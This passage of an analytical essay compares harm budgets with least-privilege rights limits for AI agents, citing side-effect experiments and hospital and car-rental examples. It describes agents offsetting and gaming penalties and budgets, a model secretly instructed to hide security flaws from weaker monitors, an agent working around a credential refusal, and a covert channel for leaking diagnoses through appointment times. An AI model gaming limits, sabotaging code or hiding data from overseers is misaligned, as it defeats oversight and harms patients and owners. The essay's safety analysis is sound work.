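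But looking ahead doesn't help once the agent has been penalised for an effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes extra time and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

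| Baseline | Leaves the sushi for the customer | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | No, in most versions | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two columns come from experiments with graded measures, and the third from working through the example.

The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues for as long as the result lasts. An agent that received a reward for every step the vase stayed intact would have no reason to break it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that a continuing reward may be large enough to outweigh harm that follows from the result, that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent still receiving rewards after it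 finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved. Later work has continued to use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises doing nothing.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a more complicated test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red ones, but its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. After each run, the researchers measure how far the green patterns differ from how they would have been without the agent. Because some growth is random, they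 compare averages over 1,000 later states.

Agents trained with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state did poorly on levels with "spawners", cells that keep producing new life at random. The agents tended to destroy the spawners, because the new patterns counted as changes. This is the sushi problem in a larger world. With heavy penalties, agents did almost nothing and never finished their tasks.

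*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with just one extra task, which a program generated from random exploration. It compared the AUP agent with one trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
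| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

These results show that a general penalty doesn't always make an agent worse at its task. But AUP left between a quarter and three quarters of the side effects, and the researchers tested most of the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Agents trained with the simple penalty for changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks, where nothing grew at random, but they usually earned no reward near spawners.

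### Choosing the weight

In SafeLife, AUP worked with a final penalty weight of 0.1. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

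Adjusting the weight of a penalty can't fix it if the penalty ignores what kind of change the agent makes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases a tonne of toxic waste and another, equally productive, releases three tonnes of oxygen, the agent chooses the toxic process at any weight above zero, unless the weight is so high that the agent shuts the plant. To prevent this, somebody has to say which waste is harmful, the kind of judgment that a general measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

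Recent work with language models has penalised specific harms instead. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask each other for favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of trap favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the drop in harm came from agents helping less. Automatic checks that showed agents which later errors their changes had caused seemed to help them grant favours more safely.

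### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's fixed weight with one that changes after every action. Their method doesn't retrain the agent. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness, U(a). Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score each action. Software then chooses the action with the highest value of

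U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default, such as leaving the decision to a person. Afterwards, the software learns the loss, ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and at most 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

α is the failure rate the owner will accept, and η scales each adjustment to λ. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one failure, which matches the accepted failure rate of one in 20.

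This gives a guarantee. Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* a weight high enough that the software always chooses the default. If the default never causes a loss, λ can't rise more than one adjustment above λ*. The total change in λ is η times the number of failures above the accepted rate, so

failures ≤ α × (number of actions) + (λ* − λ₀) / η + 1.

With λ* = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the software allows at most 11 failures above the accepted rate. That is a lot over 300 actions, where it raises the limit from 15 failures to 26, but very little over 10,000. The guarantee holds even if the tasks change or an attacker chooses them.

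Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software bugs and feature requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The default was a quick, minimal patch.

| Rule | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Issues solved |
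|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method controlled the failure rate well, but the trade-off was poor. With a target of 5%, the software accepted 15 patches with hidden flaws and solved only about seven more issues than it would have with minimal patches. This may be partly because the penalty measures how different an action looks from the default, not how dangerous it looks. If an overseer gives the default a 6 for safety, a patch that scores 9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 3.

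The method looked better in text-based games where the player can lie, steal or hurt people. With a target of 10%, avoidable violations in one game fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, and the agent kept 91% of its reward. In another game, they fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76%.

The strongest evidence for adjusting the weight comes from tests in which conditions changed. In one test with a target of 5%, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. During the dangerous period, 6.1% of the patches the method chose had hidden flaws, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote among the overseers with a threshold that also adapted. In a grid world where the amount of wildlife varied with the season, the method earned a total reward of 70, while AUP with a fixed weight earned 62 at about the same rate of harm.

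Its main limitation is that the software needs feedback on whether each action was harmful. In the patch experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had arranged for them. A company might not discover a hidden flaw for months, if at all. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens only slightly if reports have limited delays or random errors, but a patch with a flaw that nobody finds counts as a success and lowers λ.

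The guarantee also limits how often harm occurs but not how severe it is, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to rare catastrophes. An accepted rate of 5% works like an allowance, because each success loosens the rule a little. In the basic version, a long run of successes can push λ below zero, and the software then favours actions that differ from the default. The version for software patches prevents this by stopping λ at zero.

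### Applying the results to limits on AI agents

A limit on a real agent also needs a stated baseline. Suppose the car rental firm lets its agent remove 50 bookings a day, and enforces the limit by comparing the bookings table with a copy made at midnight. If customers cancel 45 bookings themselves, the agent can delete only five. An agent that handles cancellations could protect its allowance by leaving customers' requests unanswered, much as the simulated agent took the sushi. The firm could count only the agent's own deletions, but that would miss any it gets another agent to make.

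Refunds for undoing an action can cause offsetting. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared budget returns a charge when someone cancels an order. If an agent books a replacement car for a stranded customer and the firm marks the job as finished, the agent could then cancel the car to free up budget for its next job. Abolishing refunds would bring back the problem of the open door, since the agent would gain nothing by cancelling a duplicate booking. Lindner and colleagues suggest distinguishing between the result of a task, which the agent should leave in place, and the steps it took to get there, which it may undo. The rental firm could apply this by refunding a cancelled booking only after checking that the customer still has a car.

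Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent's side effects are measured against that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. A budget that runs out halfway through a job can create a similar danger. If the rental firm's agent takes the booking system offline for an update and then reaches its limit, refusing its next command leaves the system offline. The owner should therefore choose a safe way to stop for each kind of job, and reserve enough of the budget for it before the agent starts.

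The comparison has limits, because a gate outside the agent differs from a penalty the agent trained on. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any harm, whereas a gate can block an action however useful it would be. A gate also doesn't require an estimate of what the world would have been like without the agent, which the experiments could simulate in a small grid but nobody can calculate for a real company. It can instead add up charges for the actions it detects, but this leaves out any harm that nobody has assigned a charge.

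An advantage of training with a penalty is that the agent learns to look for a gentler method, such as walking around the vase, whereas a gate only stops it from walking through. But the agent also learns to exploit any gap in the penalty, which is why offsetting appeared so reliably in the experiments. An agent that has never trained with a particular gate has had no chance to learn its gaps, although it may still work around a refusal, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. If a developer trains an agent with the gate running and rewards it for finishing more tasks within the budget, the agent may learn to exploit the gate's gaps too, for example by cancelling the stranded customer's car.

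## What is lost when limits on harm replace limits on rights

Most of the designs so far combine limits on harm with some limits on rights. American stockbrokers, for example, must cap their losses and also restrict who can use their trading systems. An agent's owner who limited only harm would lose several kinds of protection, and would lose the most where the agent handles other people's secrets.

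Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule about 200 appointments a day. It could choose either of two rules.

- Under the rights rule, the agent can change appointments. It can also read five items about each patient with an open referral: name, contact details, clinic, urgency and special needs, such as an interpreter.
- Under the consequence rule, the agent can read any patient's full record, and software outside the agent charges for each one. The hospital values the harm from a leaked record at $1,000 and puts the chance of a leak at 0.1%, so the charge is $1. The budget is $500 a day. The agent can change appointments but can cancel only 20 a day.

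### Secrecy

The day's bookings use $200 of the $500 budget, so the agent could spend the other $300 on records it doesn't need. The budget limits how many records the agent can open, but not whose records they are.

The European Court of Human Rights' *I v. Finland* (2008) shows why it matters whose record is accessed. A nurse with HIV worked in one clinic of a Finnish public hospital and was a patient in another. In the early 1990s, all hospital staff could look up patients' diagnoses, and in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew hers. The hospital then restricted her record to the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name, but the court found these steps came too late.

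The best reply is that an agent differs from a human colleague. If it reads a diagnosis and no person ever sees it, the patient may not be harmed at all. The hospital could therefore let the agent read widely and restrict what it sends out, for instance to a date, a time and a clinic.

This would prevent most accidental leaks, but a compromised agent could still leak a diagnosis through the appointment times it chooses. It might book patients with HIV in the morning and everyone else in the afternoon, so that anyone who knew the code could read the diagnosis from the appointment list. With 1,000 free slots, one booking can carry up to log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, and a yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one. An agent that has never read the diagnosis can't leak it this way, although it might guess the diagnosis from the name of the clinic. This difference matters because nobody can undo a disclosure.

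### Harm to people other than the owner

The hospital sets the budget, but its patients suffer most of the harm from a leak. Suppose the hospital counts only its own costs, such as fines and letters of apology, and expects them to be $50 per leaked record. The charge per record falls to 5 cents, so $500 now covers 10,000 records a day. With a 0.1% chance of a leak per record, the hospital should expect ten leaked records a day. These leaks would do $10,000 of harm, but the hospital would count only $500 of it.

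The threat of having to pay compensation gives the hospital a reason, in theory, to count the full harm, but the Finnish case suggests that compensation can fall well short of it. The nurse claimed about €38,000 for financial losses, including lost earnings and the sale of her home. The European Court of Human Rights awarded her only the €5,771.80 that she had to pay towards the hospital's legal costs, because it saw no sufficient causal link between the hospital's failure and her other losses. It also awarded her €8,000 for distress and €20,000 for her own legal costs. The judgment came 16 years after she first became suspicious. The court held that a right to claim compensation was not enough, and that the state owed her practical protection "to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place".

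An owner also chooses the agent's rights, so a careless hospital can grant too many rights just as it can set too large a budget. But a patient can challenge a right by asking why scheduling requires it, and the answer doesn't depend on how much harm the hospital is willing to tolerate. A consequence limit could give patients similar protection if a regulator or a patients' representative set the charges.

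### Repeated harm below the cap

Even with the charge at $1, an agent that spent its whole daily budget on 250 working days a year would open 125,000 records. By the hospital's estimate, about 125 of them would leak, even though the agent stayed within budget every day.

A cap on the total also doesn't control who suffers the harm. The agent could use all 20 cancellations on the same patient. It might also learn to cancel appointments for patients who need an interpreter, because those appointments take longer to book. The hospital could add a limit for each patient and compare cancellations between groups. It should also investigate every leak it finds, even those within the budget, so that staff don't come to see a certain number of leaks as normal.

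The reply here is strong because a list of rights doesn't cap how much an agent can do with them. An agent with the right to change appointments can cancel every one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from four other countries, describes an agent with broad write access for installing software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. But a cap might not have helped either, since deleting one set of logs is a small action. It would have been better to let the agent write only to the locations where updates are installed.

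### Using up the budget as an attack

A budget gives an attacker a new way to stop legitimate work. Someone could send 500 fake requests through the hospital's website before 9:00, each making the agent open a record. This would use up the budget, and the agent couldn't book anyone else until the next day.

Login systems have a similar problem. If an account locks after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. The block caused by using up a daily budget is also temporary, but a patient who needs urgent care may not be able to wait a day.

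The hospital could reserve part of the budget for urgent referrals from doctors, limit how much each sender can use, and have a receptionist take over when the budget runs out. Simply raising the budget would be a mistake, because an attacker might exhaust it with harmless requests every morning for a week, wait for the hospital to raise it to $5,000, and then steal ten times as many records.

Under the rights rule, reading one patient's details doesn't affect whether the agent can read the next patient's, so this attack fails. But restricting the agent's rights doesn't stop an attacker from overloading the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "sponge attacks", which make an agent waste computing power or calls to other services.

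### What an auditor can check

To test a right, an auditor can use the agent's account to request a diagnosis and see whether the server refuses. To test the $1 charge, the auditor has to know whether the chance of a leak is really 0.1%. If the hospital ran n independent tests and saw no leaks, it could be 95% confident that the chance was below roughly

3 / n

so it would need about 3,000 tests without a leak. For a chance of one in a million, it would need about three million. The result would also apply only to the kinds of attack in the tests.

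Dykstra proposes conditions under which people can be accountable for a system they only partly understand, including stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, a record of what remains unknown, and regular updates. For the 0.1% estimate, the hospital would keep the test results, name the person who accepted them, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed. An auditor could then judge the estimate, but could not confirm it as directly as a refusal. The agent's own approval of the estimate would not help because, as Dykstra points out, nobody is responsible for that approval unless the organisation assigns the responsibility.

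The two rules differ less than this suggests. An auditor can count cancellations or payments exactly, so the difficulty applies only to charges that depend on an estimate. Testing one account also doesn't rule out the agent having another way in, such as the stray token at PocketOS.

### AC-6 and the GDPR

Least privilege is control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue. It covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well, and permits only the access needed for assigned tasks. A consequence limit alone can't satisfy this. An agent that opens 300 records it doesn't need violates AC-6 even if nothing leaks and it stays within its budget.

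Some ways of limiting consequences count towards AC-6. One of its optional additions is a form of containment that divides a system into separate domains, such as virtual machines, so that a user can have more rights inside one than outside it. Other additions are logging the use of powerful functions and regularly reviewing whether people still need their rights.

Other rules make parts of the catalogue binding, though it is not itself a law. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses an addition to AC-6 that stops software from running with more rights than the person using it. FedRAMP's *Access Control* applies this to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. If the hospital followed the same rule, a receptionist who can't read diagnoses couldn't get them by asking the agent.

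Similarly, Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to process by default only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". This limit applies to who can access the data as well as to how much is collected. *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), tells organisations to give access on a need-to-know basis and says health data needs much stronger protection than public business contacts.

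A harm budget alone would not satisfy the GDPR, because the test is whether the agent needs the data, not how much harm is likely. But Article 25 also requires safeguards that take account of the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights and freedoms, and a budget could be one such safeguard. A hospital's budget would therefore need to count those risks, not only the hospital's own costs.

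Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a further problem for open-ended agents, because it requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. "Scheduling appointments" is a specific purpose, but "whatever staff ask for" probably isn't. The GDPR doesn't cover an agent that handles no personal data, such as one that only orders machine parts. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in late October 2026.

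### Official guidance on agents

Guidance on AI agents also favours limits on rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call strict least privilege critical and say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. They warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could later exploit an outdated approval. Official guidance in Singapore and China recommends least privilege for agents too.

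The security agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice excludes the hospital's agent under either rule, or at least limits it to a calendar with no medical details.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says organisations shouldn't give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* equates managing an agent's access to personal data with least privilege. It also reports that some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, while others preferred wider access because context helps an agent do better work. The ICO warns that organisations might respond by defining their purposes too broadly.

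The ICO doesn't reject consequence limits. One of its examples is an agent that can make purchases up to a set amount and must ask permission to spend more. It published these views in a January 2026 report that, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, was explicitly not intended as guidance.

### The hospital's agent under each rule

| What the agent tries to do | Rights rule | Consequence rule |
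|---|---|---|
| Book a patient who has an open referral | Allowed | Allowed, for $1 |
| Read a nurse's HIV diagnosis | Refused | Allowed, for $1 |
| Open 1,000 full records because of a planted instruction | Refused | Stopped after 500 at most |
| Cancel 400 appointments by mistake | Allowed | Stopped after 20 |
| Give an urgent patient a date that is too late | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules also detect different problems. A scheduling agent has no reason to request a diagnosis, so under the rights rule a single refused request is a useful warning. Under the consequence rule, the same request looks like any other $1 charge. But the consequence rule would raise an alarm at the 21st cancellation. Under the rights rule, the hospital might not notice the cancellations until patients complained. Neither rule detects the late appointment, so the hospital would need a separate check that compares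 each date with the patient's urgency.

If the nurse complained that her diagnosis had leaked, a hospital using the rights rule could show that the agent's account had no access to it. Under the consequence rule, the hospital could use its log to show whether the agent had opened her record, but it might struggle to prove that the agent hadn't passed the diagnosis on.

Even that log would be better than the one the Finnish nurse had. Her hospital recorded only the last five uses of a file, by department rather than by person, and deleted this information when the file went back to the archive. She lost in the Finnish courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had looked at her record without permission. The European Court of Human Rights said that either tighter access or a full log would have put her in a better position. The hospital should log every access whichever rule it chooses.

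The consequence rule gives better proof about the cancellations. With it, the hospital can show that the agent cancelled no more than 20 appointments on any day, while the list of rights shows only that the agent could have cancelled them all.

### Harms for which no budget is acceptable

An agent shouldn't be given a budget for some harms, such as a patient's death or the disclosure of an HIV diagnosis. Money can't put them right, and the patient hasn't agreed to bear them for the hospital's convenience.

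The hospital can't enforce this by giving such a harm an infinite charge. Any booking at the HIV clinic carries a small chance that the letter will go to the wrong address. A small chance multiplied by an infinite charge is still infinite, so the software would refuse every booking. The JASON panel made a related point about secret documents when it said the tolerable number of losses had to be above zero.

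The hospital should instead put a ceiling on particular actions that scheduling doesn't require, however much budget remains. The agent should never be able to:

- send a diagnosis or clinical notes outside the hospital;
- change a prescription;
- delete the only copy of a record;
- edit its own access log, permissions or budget.

The last of these may harm nobody directly, but every other limit depends on it. Some risk will remain, because someone has to schedule appointments, and a late one can also lead to a death. The hospital can accept that risk without allowing the agent a set number of late appointments.

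### Where a consequence limit protects better

A limit on consequences protects better than a limit on rights when an agent needs a right for its ordinary work and the danger comes from how much the agent uses it. The scheduling agent has to be able to cancel appointments, so the only way to prevent 400 mistaken cancellations is to limit the number. Knight Capital's trading program likewise needed the right to send orders, and no list of rights could have allowed its first order but blocked its millionth.

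When a company runs a fleet of purchasing agents, each order may be within the rights of the agent that placed it, and only a shared budget limits the total. Such a budget is easiest to justify when the money is the company's own and the company could recover from losing it.

A consequence limit can also be better when refusing access is more dangerous than granting it. In the Finnish case, the government argued that the hospital couldn't check every request for a record in advance, because staff often needed records immediately. This is a good argument for letting doctors open a small number of records in emergencies without prior approval. A scheduling agent rarely faces such emergencies, so it can usually wait for a person to approve any access beyond its ordinary rights.
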